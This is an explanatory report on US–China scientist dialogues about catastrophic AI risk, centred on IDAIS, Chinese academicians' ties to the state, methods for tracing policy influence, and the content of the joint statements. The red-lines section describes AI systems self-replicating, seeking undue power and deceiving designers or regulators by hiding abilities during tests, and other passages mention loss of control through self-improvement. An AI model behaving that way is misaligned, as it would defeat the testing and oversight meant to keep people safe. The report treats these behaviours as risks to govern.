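# State-linked senior scientists in US–China dialogue on catastrophic AI risk

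## Unofficial diplomacy, national academies and catastrophic AI risk

Since October 2023, a small group of senior Chinese scientists has met researchers from Western countries to discuss how AI could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent it. Their main forum is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose participants sign joint warnings in their own names. Most of the Chinese participants are state-linked senior scientists, meaning eminent researchers who hold no government office but are tied to the state by membership of a national academy, a public post, an advisory role or access to leaders. Scientists from East and West held similar meetings on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, most famously at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957.

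Texts from such meetings do not bind governments, but participants hope to influence them, and some believe they have. Judging whether they are right requires some terms from diplomacy and AI research, and a way to distinguish influence from coincidence.

### The three tracks

Diplomats classify talks between countries by who takes part, and call talks between governments Track I. American and Chinese officials held their first Track I dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start one (Xu and Sun, *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, 2024).

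Track II talks involve only private experts. R. David Edelman, an American specialist in technology policy, has spent seven years in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, which he discussed in *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast episode from the Washington think tank Brookings. Track 1.5 talks also include officials, who attend unofficially. An Australian non-governmental organisation has run such dialogues for nearly two decades, according to the Institute for Regional Security's *Track 1.5 Diplomacy*.

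Track II diplomacy has loose boundaries. Jones (2015), in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, notes that participants range from people with no part in official life, to people who hold no office but are very close to their governments, to officials acting in a private capacity. State-linked senior scientists fall in the middle of that range. The meetings they attend are formally Track II, but some of these scientists can report to officials afterwards.

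The former American diplomat Joseph Montville gave two reasons why a government might tolerate, or even want, talks it does not control, in a definition that researchers at Princeton University adopted. Unofficial participants can explore solutions without bargaining for advantage, and they can prepare public opinion so that leaders run less risk in making peace. Privacy helps with the first purpose. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who joined several AI dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, said in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that people speak more candidly when nobody expects a public consensus from them. IDAIS participants give up some of that freedom to reach the public as well as officials, by publishing consensus statements that they draft and sign as individuals.

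IDAIS's membership is also unusual. Xu and Sun observed in June 2024 that most participants in Track II dialogues on AI were foreign-policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or people from industry. They feared that these groups would dwell on geopolitical rivalry and neglect technical questions, such as how to test an AI system for safety.

Bringing in technical experts also carries risks, however, and *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes two. Participants might share knowledge that helps a rival build more dangerous systems, because some safety techniques also make a system more useful. Training a model on human feedback, for example, makes it easier to steer and therefore more useful to its owner for any purpose, including a military one. Participants might also reveal how advanced their country's systems are, against their government's wishes.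 Guest and Williams therefore recommend topics that carry little of either risk, including risk assessment before a model's release, audits by outsiders and "red lines" that no developer should cross.

### National academies

A national academy is a body of eminent scientists who elect new members for their achievements. Most also advise their governments, and many maintain contacts with academies abroad. The American and Chinese academies do all of this, but they have different relationships with the state.

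The US Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 as a private, non-profit institution. Its charter obliges it to investigate scientific questions when a government department asks. Federal agencies pay for much of this work, but no official appoints the members, and the academy chooses its own president.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which the new communist government founded in 1949, is part of the state. It answers to the State Council, China's cabinet, which appoints its president. It also runs around a hundred research institutes and employs tens of thousands of people, whereas its American counterpart has no such network. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, founded in 1994, also answers to the State Council. Members of both academies hold the title *yuanshi*, or academician, which is a state-recognised honour as well as a mark of esteem among colleagues.

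An American academician who criticises government policy abroad therefore risks little with the academy. A Chinese academician has more to lose, and foreigners often take an academician's presence at a meeting as a sign that the Chinese government does not object. That inference is reasonable but limited, because the title does not authorise its holder to speak for the government, and officials may tolerate a meeting without agreeing with its conclusions.

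Chinese scientists' closer ties to the state also give them access to policymakers. Sheehan writes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that senior academics in China often have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers. They tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, while technology executives often dominate the debate in the United States. Sheehan's examples include Wen Gao, who directs a major AI laboratory, serves on several high-level advisory bodies, and has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership.

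### Catastrophic AI risk and the word *anquan*

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of a pandemic or a war. This harm could come from misuse, in which people use an AI system as a weapon or to obtain one. Guest and Williams mention systems that make it easier to acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or that enable powerful cyberattacks. The harm could also come from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop it.

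In a 2021 paper that Sheehan summarises, Gao and several co-authors described one way people could lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities comparable to a person's. Such a system might repeatedly improve its own design until its abilities far exceeded those of the people in charge of it. Without sufficient countermeasures, they wrote, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

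Competition between countries could make an accident more likely. Guest and Williams point out that resources spent on safety cannot also be used to make a system more capable, so a close race gives developers an incentive to neglect safety. An accident in one country might also harm others, so each government has a reason to care about its rivals' precautions.

Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and when one might happen. Sheehan notes that some people in AI policy regard catastrophic risk as a distraction from present harms, such as biased sentencing algorithms. State-linked Chinese scientists also disagree. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while the computer scientist Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, argued for urgently shifting research towards safety.

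Language adds a further difficulty, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and readers can tell which one a writer intends only from context. When a Chinese official calls for "AI safety", an English reader may think of measures against loss of control, but the official may have meant protecting computer networks, state control over a strategic technology, or censoring political content.

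Two cases from Sheehan's article show how context helps. China's internet regulator required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations in its first AI regulations, which covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. These evaluations were largely meant to stop the spread of politically sensitive content and had nothing to do with catastrophe. In July 2024, the Communist Party's leadership called for an oversight system for AI *anquan* in a major policy decision. The clause appeared in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, and a separate section covered AI-generated content. Sheehan concludes that the party meant large-scale threats to the public, though which threats remained unclear.

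### What counts as a change of position

A government's official risk position is what it says or does about a danger. It can change at three levels.

The first level is wording. In October 2023 Xi introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative with a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". A few weeks later China joined the United States and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of advanced AI issued at a summit in Britain. Both were changes in what China's leaders would publicly endorse. Neither committed them to much, since the declaration, as Sheehan remarks, placed no new requirements on its signatories.

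At the second level, a government creates an institution, such as an office, a research body or a regular channel of communication. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, announced on 26 September that China and the United States had agreed to establish a dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Institutions need staff and time, so they are better evidence of concern than words. But they can lapse. Two years after the Geneva meeting, Edelman was discussing the prospects for renewed official talks on AI.

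The third level is binding commitments, which place a government or its companies under a legal duty, such as the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. China and the United States have no similar commitments on AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that their leaders ended the September 2026 summit without a formal AI agreement.

Observing a change at any level does not explain what caused it. After meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents as an American proposal, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). His description identifies the government that proposed the idea, but not who first thought of it or persuaded officials to adopt it.

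### Checks for influence

If scientists sign a statement and a government later changes its position, four checks help to establish whether the statement caused the change. Political scientists call this process tracing. The analyst reconstructs a decision step by step and asks what evidence each possible cause would have left behind. Evidence is weak if it would probably exist whether or not the scientists had any influence.

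The first test of a claim that a statement influenced an official decision is whether the statement came before the decision. If it came after, it cannot have been the cause. If it came before, that is only weak evidence of influence, because scientists and officials often react to the same events. For example, both groups in China began to talk more about AI risk after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

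Distinctive phrases that recur from one text to another are stronger evidence of influence. Sheehan traces Xi's 2023 phrase about human control to nearly identical wording in ethical norms issued in September 2021 by an expert committee of China's science ministry. Lan Xue, a prominent scholar of technology policy, chaired the committee. The match suggests that a domestic advisory committee influenced the wording, although "human control" is a common enough idea that Xi's drafters could have taken it from elsewhere. The match does not support the claim that IDAIS was the source, because the committee published its norms two years before the first IDAIS meeting.

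The third check is a documented route from scientist to decision-maker, such as a briefing, a memorandum or the minutes of an advisory body. Some organisers provide this route themselves. According to an article from Carnegie Corporation of New York, staff of the Middle East Institute in Washington regularly brief officials in the United States and abroad after meetings of the institute's Middle East Dialogue. A briefing proves that officials had the chance to hear an idea, but not that they used it.

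Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, gave NPR an unusually full account of how ideas moved from Track II dialogues into official talks. After China and the United States broke off military talks in 2022, Beran and her colleagues floated ideas in Track II dialogues about the level and topics of renewed talks, then took them into formal negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to resume the talks. Because Beran knew both the dialogues and the negotiations, her account is strong evidence that Track II mattered. But the ideas came from the government, and the private experts helped officials test a plan without necessarily changing anyone's mind.

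Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told NPR that years of Track II dialogue had made possible the 2024 agreement between the US and Chinese leaders that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. He may be right, but he took part in the dialogues and so has a reason to believe they mattered. Records from the two governments would be better evidence.

China signed the Bletchley Declaration after eminent Chinese scientists had issued public warnings, which may have influenced officials. Sheehan offers another explanation, that Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about being excluded from international rule-making and signing kept them involved. Both motives may have contributed, and we can't distinguish them from the signature alone.

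The checks can be applied together to a hypothetical case. In June, forty scientists publish a statement urging governments to make AI companies report serious failures. In September, the industry ministry in one scientist's country issues a rule requiring these reports. That scientist sits on the ministry's advisory panel, and newspapers credit the statement for the rule.

A historian later opens the ministry's files and finds that officials had begun drafting the rule in February, after a faulty AI system shut down a regional power grid. They had copied the key terms, including a 24-hour deadline, from an old rule on chemical plants. The scientists' statement contained no deadline. The scientist had first seen the draft at a panel meeting in April. The public dates were consistent with the scientists influencing the rule, and the panel gave them a way to do so, but the power failure caused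 the rule. The scientists may even have got the idea from the ministry. If a clause had first appeared in the June statement and entered the draft in July on the panel's advice, the scientists could claim credit for that clause, but still not for the rule.

### Epistemic communities

The best-known theory of how experts influence governments is political scientist Peter Haas's theory of epistemic communities. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim.

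Experts gain influence when leaders face an unfamiliar technical problem and may not know what their own country's interests are. Leaders turn to them to explain causes and consequences and to propose policies. If experts in several countries hold the same beliefs, their governments receive similar advice and find it easier to agree. Some of the experts then take posts in public bodies, where they can sustain the policy. Haas applied the idea to pollution in the Mediterranean and to the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applied it to nuclear arms control and found that a community of American experts played a key role. That community was a set of factions with some common ground against shared opponents, which suggests that experts need not agree on everything to have an effect.

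David Toke objected that Haas credits experts with too much influence at the expense of interest groups and social movements. Dunlop, in *Epistemic Communities*, defended Haas against part of this criticism but accepted that the theory has trouble with the role of other groups. Demortain (2017) went further and argued that an epistemic community is more a label for loose sets of experts who circulate knowledge and successfully claim it as their own than a cohesive group that causes policy change. Cross (2013), in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities*, argued that such communities vary in influence, so their influence should be investigated case by case.

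The theory's main weakness is that governments choose which experts to hear. Adler allowed for this by writing of the "political selection" of ideas, in which experts produce several ideas and politicians pick the ones that suit them. Leaders who already want a policy can appoint advisers who favour it, and the advice will then match the policy without having caused it. The problem arises in any country, but it is acute in China, where the state confers the honours, fills the advisory bodies and can decide who travels abroad. Selected experts can still have influence, because a government may choose a scientist whose general outlook it likes and then learn from that scientist about a danger it had overlooked. A record of what officials believed or planned before they heard the advice would help show whether it influenced them.

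## How senior scientists come to take part: posts, honours and invitations

Leading Chinese AI scientists have several kinds of ties to the state, and a scientist can have one without the others. Andrew Yao and Wen Gao are academicians, and Ya-Qin Zhang holds an academy title for foreigners. Lan Xue and Yi Zeng advise the government but belong to neither academy. All except Gao have signed IDAIS statements.

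### Academicians

Yao belongs to the national science academies of both China and the United States. He grew up in Taiwan and spent about thirty years at American universities, earning doctorates from Harvard and the University of Illinois and teaching at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton. He was elected to the US National Academy of Sciences in 1998 and won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 2000, according to Tsinghua University's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*. In 2004 he moved to Tsinghua, in Beijing, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences made him a foreign member. Xinhua's *Nobel laureate, Turing Award Winner Become Chinese Citizens* (2017) reports that he later gave up his foreign citizenship and became a full academician, which the academy announced in February 2017. He remains a foreign member of the American academy, according to ASHK's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, a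 profile from Hong Kong's academy of sciences.

Andrew Yao's main posts are at Tsinghua, where he is dean of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and, since April 2024, of the College of AI. He has established four AI institutes across China since 2018, and his former students founded companies such as Pony.ai, which makes self-driving vehicles, according to TIME's *Andrew Yao* (2024).

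Yao's best-known contact with China's leadership is an exchange of letters with Xi in 2024. Yao wrote first, describing his two decades of teaching and research at Tsinghua and expressing his determination to contribute to "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", one of Xi's slogans. Xi's reply praised his service to the country and encouraged him to train innovative scientists and help China become self-reliant in technology. Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024) summarises both letters without mentioning the dangers of AI. Yao told Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that the reply made his responsibilities feel heavier. The exchange is good evidence that Xi publicly holds Yao in high esteem, which may make officials more willing to listen to him, but it is not evidence that Yao advises Xi on AI risk.

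Academicians as a group also see Xi at ceremonies. On 24 June 2024, both academies held their general assemblies as part of a national science conference in the Great Hall of the People, where Xi presented the country's top science prize to two academicians (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2024). Such occasions confer prestige but offer little chance to discuss policy.

Gao has closer working ties to the government. He is the founding director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-funded AI research institution, according to The Wire China. In 2017 he joined a 27-member committee that advises the Ministry of Science and Technology on AI. *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists him as an academician. Yet IDAIS does not list him among the signatories of its first three statements.

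The Chinese Academy of Engineering elected Zhang a foreign academician in November 2021, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua professors, alumni elected CAS and CAE members*. The Chinese Academy of Sciences formally created its own foreign academician title in 1994. Its Communist Party leadership had raised the idea several times in May 1979, according to Li and Peng (2017). In a 1983 proposal, the academy cited a recent speech in which Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, suggested that such a title could help enlist ethnic Chinese scholars abroad in building the country.

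Zhang's career partly fits the pattern Deng had in mind. He studied in China, earned a doctorate in the United States, and worked for Microsoft from 1999 to 2014, according to Tsinghua University's *Ya-Qin Zhang*. He was then president of Baidu, the Chinese search company, until 2019, and has led Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research since 2020. Tsinghua University also reports that he received the Chinese Government Friendship Award, the state's highest honour for foreign experts. The award is an honour rather than an advisory post, and he may owe much of his influence to his years in industry.

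### Advisers outside the academies

Xue studies technology policy rather than computer science. He sat on the same 2017 committee as Gao, but as a professor. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes him as an important external adviser to the State Council. He also heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which has made recommendations on China's domestic AI rules. Xue lacks the academicians' title but has a clearer advisory role than Yao, who is not on the 2017 committee's list.

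Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation, a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. This makes him an employee of the academy, not an academician, though foreign readers can easily confuse the two. He sits on the national AI governance committee that Xue has chaired, and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models for safety. He has also served on a United Nations advisory body on AI and briefed the Security Council on AI risks, including human extinction.

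Fu Ying often appears beside these scientists, but she is a former diplomat who served as vice minister of foreign affairs. She now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held dialogues with American think tanks on AI and national security. She led work on a set of AI principles as early as 2019 and has signed three IDAIS statements. Her foreign ministry experience helps the group judge what governments might accept, but her signature adds no scientific authority to claims about how AI systems behave.

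### The Western participants

The best-known Western participants are Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. Both have won the Turing Award and are fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Hinton also has a Nobel Prize. Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, is the only one of the three who works in the United States.

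Bengio has the closest link to governments. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review that grew out of a mandate from world leaders at the 2023 Bletchley summit. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, shares the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state in the second edition that the independent writing team had full discretion over its content. Even so, Bengio's position resembles that of the Chinese advisers in that governments support his work and receive the results.

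IDAIS lists no signatory with a post in the US federal government. A few signatories hold or have held public office elsewhere. Mary Robinson was president of Ireland, and Ong Chen Hui signed the 2024 Venice statement while an assistant chief executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator. At least two China-based participants, Yao and HongJiang Zhang, belong to American academies. The US National Academy of Engineering elected Zhang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, as an international member in 2022, according to Tsinghua University's *Congratulations! Prof. ZHANG Hongjiang was Elected as an International Member* (2022).

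### Routes into a dialogue

IDAIS began with invitations between peers. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting in October 2023. At least two of them, Bengio and Yao, had already worked together, publishing a paper on extreme AI risks with Hinton and Xue earlier that month, as Sheehan recounts. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, supports the meetings.

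The organisers also maintain these relationships between meetings. In March 2026 Fynn Heide, who heads the Safe AI Forum, led a delegation to Yao's college for a seminar on AI safety, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The fifth IDAIS meeting opened in London the next month. A senior scientist's colleagues may come to take part in the same way. Tianxing He, who signed the Venice statement, works at two institutes that Yao leads.

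A post at an institute that hosts talks gives a scientist a different kind of access, because hosts can suggest topics and guests and bring foreign visitors and officials together. Yao is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which helped to host the 2025 IDAIS meeting. Xue's institute at Tsinghua organises international conferences, and Fu's centre holds its own dialogues. Yao also chairs the academic committee of Xue's institute, according to his Tsinghua University profile, and its members include Gao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Russell, according to Tsinghua University's *Academic Committee*. Russell therefore has a formal role at a Chinese institute, and Gao has a connection to the IDAIS founders even though he did not sign their early statements.

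Governments nominate scientists too. The *International AI Safety Report* has an expert advisory panel whose members comment on drafts and promote the findings in their own countries. According to the July 2025 panel list, China nominated Zeng and the United States nominated Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, lists China but not the United States among the nominating countries. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang contributed to that edition as senior advisers, a group of leading researchers that includes Hinton and Russell and is separate from the government nominees.

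Official appointments can bring in quite different people. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed two Chinese scientists to a new 40-member scientific panel on AI: Jian Wang, an academician and cloud computing expert, and Haitao Song, who heads a research institute in Shanghai, according to NewPages' *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected* (2026). Neither had signed any of the first three IDAIS statements. The panel also has a more direct route to governments than IDAIS does. Its first report informed a meeting of all 193 UN member states in Geneva that summer, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

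National academies can also send delegations to each other, as the American academy did for talks on nuclear weapons with Soviet and later Chinese scientists. IDAIS held its London meeting at the Royal Society, the UK's science academy, according to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang* (2026). But the hosts were the Safe AI Forum and a research group at the University of Oxford, and no academy was named as a host in Venice or Shanghai either. Yao belongs to both countries' academies, but this personal link does not make IDAIS a dialogue between the academies. The IDAIS record also doesn't show whether the US National Academies have discussed AI risk with Chinese counterparts separately.

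### Permission and discipline

Chinese universities are public institutions, and their staff generally need the institution's permission to travel abroad on official business. Singer and colleagues point out that university presidents are usually party officials, so the employer who grants permission usually answers to the party as well. Permission to travel is different from permission to sign a statement, and readers cannot tell from a signature on an IDAIS statement whether an official read the text beforehand.

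Academicians can also lose their title. Under the charter that the Chinese Academy of Sciences revised in 2014, members who take foreign nationality automatically give up the title. The academy revokes the title of members who harm the national interest or break the law, and urges members to resign over serious misconduct. *Two Academies Revise Their Charters* (Zifa Sun, 2014) reported that the Chinese Academy of Engineering adopted similar rules. "National interest" is a broad phrase, so academicians who sign statements with foreigners have reason to consider how officials will interpret it.

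The same reform gave scientists more control over who becomes an academician. Ministries, local governments, research institutes and universities lost the right to nominate candidates, which left nominations to existing members and learned societies. The title therefore reflects colleagues' judgement as well as the state's approval.

Participants' access to senior Chinese officials is better evidence that the government tolerated the meetings in China than anything in the academies' rules. According to IDAIS, participants presented their statement to senior Chinese officials after both the Beijing meeting in March 2024 and the Shanghai meeting in July 2025. Officials who objected to the dialogue probably would not have received the participants, though those who did may not have approved the wording.

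### Academics' weight in Chinese and American policy

Sheehan claims that senior academics have a stronger voice in Chinese policy than in American policy, and the membership of official committees offers some support for this. Seventeen of the 27 members of the science ministry's 2017 committee were academicians, and only five came from industry. Singer and colleagues also describe academics as a main channel for policy ideas in China, where they often advise senior party leaders.

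The United States also has expert committees. In April 2022 the Department of Commerce announced the first members of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which also had 27 members and would advise the president and federal agencies (Nextgov, *27 Artificial Intelligence Experts First To Serve On Commerce Advisory Board*, 2022). Having an advisory committee therefore does not distinguish the two countries, and a seat on one does not guarantee influence.

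CSET found that Chinese media had reported only one event after the launch that the whole Chinese committee attended. This was a February 2019 conference of the office that promotes the national AI plan, which is made up of representatives from 15 ministries and commissions. Wanli Min, a committee member from industry, described the committee's job as strategic guidance, particularly on developing China's AI industry. Academics could have had a strong voice in that work without discussing catastrophic risk.

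Chinese executives can also meet the country's top leaders. Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the AI company DeepSeek, met Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of releasing a successful model in January 2025, Singer and colleagues report. Nominations to the *International AI Safety Report* panel fit Sheehan's claim better, since China nominated a professor and the United States a government lawyer. But Brazil, Chile and India also nominated academics, so China's choice was not unusual.

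Chinese academics clearly have formal standing as advisers. It is plausible that they also change policy more often than American academics do, but the evidence for this is mainly the judgement of specialists such as Sheehan. Establishing it would require comparing policy decisions in both countries.

### The mouthpiece objection

A sceptic could argue that these scientists tell foreigners what the Chinese government wants them to hear. The government gains from appearing responsible about AI, and it can reward scientists who help and punish those who embarrass it. Western participants might then mistake diplomacy for scientific agreement.

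Some evidence supports this view. Singer and colleagues think that the government backed CnAISDA, the safety body that several of these people helped to build, mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. In a newspaper article about CnAISDA's launch, Fu also defended open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Bengio had warned that releasing increasingly powerful models this way could be catastrophic. Fu replied that openness makes problems easier to detect, even if it also makes misuse easier. Her argument may be sincere, but it also suits China's AI industry, which includes many of the leading open-source developers.

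Yao's record is harder to explain this way. He began mentioning AI safety in public talks around 2020, according to Sheehan, about three years before Xi called for AI to remain under human control. In July 2024, weeks after Xi had encouraged him to train talent and promote self-reliance, Yao told a large AI conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species. Without action, he said, "we are going to be eliminated". A scientist only repeating official messages would probably have chosen milder words. Gao's more relaxed view of AGI at the same conference also suggests that the speakers were not all expected to take the same position. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, conclude that the experts behind CnAISDA appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk.

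Scientists with state ties can still be sincere, and defenders of the dialogues can argue that those ties make them useful. A Chinese researcher without them might speak more freely but would struggle to get a meeting with a minister. In Beijing in 2024, IDAIS participants presented their proposals directly to senior officials, who responded with enthusiasm, according to IDAIS. The organisers have an interest in reporting a warm reception, but the meeting gave the scientists direct access to officials, which a public letter would not have guaranteed.

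Access helps only if a scientist uses it to tell officials something they do not already believe, and the ties that provide access also make it riskier to be frank. Outsiders rarely learn what scientists say in private. But they can check a technical claim, such as whether an AI system deceived its testers, without trusting the person who made it. A state-linked scientist's account of what the Chinese government intends is much harder to check, so the objection that these scientists are mouthpieces is stronger for such accounts.

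## What the joint statements say and who signed them

IDAIS participants have published a consensus statement after each of their five meetings. The statements are good evidence of what the signatories were willing to ask for in public, because they are dated and anyone can compare them. The evidence about how participants wrote them and what officials thought of them is weaker, because it comes mostly from the organisers and the participants' own institutions.

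### Ditchley Park, October 2023

The first meeting took place from 18 to 20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety group in California, organised it with the Ditchley Foundation and the Berkeley research centre that Russell founded. One purpose was to inform talks between governments, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The organisers released the statement on 31 October, the day before the British government's AI summit opened at Bletchley Park. Some reports confuse the two places. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, for example, places the scientists' meeting at Bletchley.

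The full text appears in English and Chinese in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories warned that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity within decades. They called on governments to make developers register any model above a certain level of capability, including copies of open-source models, and to monitor large data centres, track AI accidents and require independent audits. They also called on governments to define red lines, which the signatories did not specify, and to ensure the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses one, along with all its copies. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross these lines.

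The signatories' most precise demand was that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and that government agencies fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. But they did not define safety research. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on AI research, which makes its target $1 billion. If it already spends $800 million on making its models follow instructions reliably, and counts all of that as safety, it needs to spend only another $200 million to meet the demand.

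The English and Chinese versions differ slightly. Auditors would check "information security and model safety" in the English version, but the Chinese text uses *anquan* for both "security" and "safety". In English, developers "should" satisfy regulators about the red lines, but in Chinese they must do so to obtain the regulator's approval, which sounds more like a licensing system.

More than twenty people attended and some of them signed, according to Tsinghua AIR, the institute Ya-Qin Zhang founded. The list of signatories has 19 names. Most are academics, but the others include a former head of the British government's AI office, an official of the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation) and a doctoral student. Four signatories worked in China: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng and HongJiang Zhang. Only Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were Chinese academicians. The organisers reported no meeting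 with officials.

### Beijing, March 2024

The next meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR.AI, hosted it with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), participants discussed research and regulation on the first day and agreed on a statement. On the second day they presented its proposals to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI.

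This time the participants said what the red lines should be. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five, which the signatories described as an incomplete list:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create a system of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and help.
- No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
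- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No AI system should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

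The rule against deception helps enforce the other four. Regulators learn what a model can do mainly by testing it, so a model that hid its abilities during tests could pass them and still be dangerous.

Several of the lines restrict what a system is able to do, so a model could cross them in a laboratory without harming anyone. Enforcement could therefore begin before any harm occurs, but it would require agreement on how to measure an ability. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" also leave much to the regulator's judgment. Many cases would fall between a model that finds a published chemistry paper, which probably does not cross the line on weapons, and one that corrects a failed attempt to make nerve gas, which probably does.

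To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to register large training runs as well as finished models. They also wanted a country's access to global markets to depend on whether an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. They repeated the demand that developers and government funders spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

IDAIS lists 24 signatories, 13 of whom worked in China. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were again the only Chinese academicians, but industry had a larger presence. The signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese model developer, and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Both endorsed a spending target that their employers would have had to meet, although their signatures did not commit the companies to it.

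The presence of Chinese officials signalled "tacit official endorsement for the forum and its outcomes", according to the Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks*. It is weaker evidence that they supported the text, because they arrived after the scientists had agreed on it, according to FAR.AI. The Financial Times reported that the statement was released in the days after the meeting, which left time for changes, though neither account mentions any.

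Other organisations later took up the idea of red lines. The World Economic Forum (2025) proposed limits on AI behaviour, including bans on unauthorised self-replication and breaking into computer systems, and noted that IDAIS had explored a similar concept.

### Venice, September 2024

The participants turned to enforcement at their Venice meeting, which the Safe AI Forum hosted with the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, from 5 to 8 September 2024. They wrote the statement in the first half of the meeting and then presented it to policy experts who joined them, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. Tsinghua AIR's *AI Safety Is a "Global Public Good"* (2024) reports that Fu, Xue and Zeng took part remotely.

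IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) has three main proposals. The first is a set of agreements on emergencies. Each country would create an authority to detect and respond to AI accidents. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on registering models, reporting incidents, and "tripwires" (warning signs chosen in advance that trigger a response).

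Under the next proposal, a safety assurance framework, regulators would set early-warning thresholds at levels of ability where a model might be close to crossing a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince scientists that the design was safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer continued training or released the model. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks could shut the model down if someone used it in conditions that the safety case did not cover.

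Engineers already write safety cases in other industries, but the signatories conceded that the science needed to control very advanced AI does not yet exist and that tests give only a rough picture of a model. Developers of the most powerful systems might therefore be unable to produce a convincing safety case. The signatories would presumably want such systems delayed, but developers might reject the standard instead.

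Their remaining proposal was to fund research on verification, so that governments could check safety claims without trusting the developer or country that made them. For example, auditors could inspect records, or hardware on AI chips could help confirm what a country had declared about a large training run. The signatories hoped such methods would make agreements between rivals possible, as verification had in the past. They also asked states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation, separate from competition over capabilities.

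This text omits the demand for a third of research spending. It instead proposes that states, companies, philanthropists and experts support independent funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. This also changes who would control the money, since companies could have met the earlier target with their own research.

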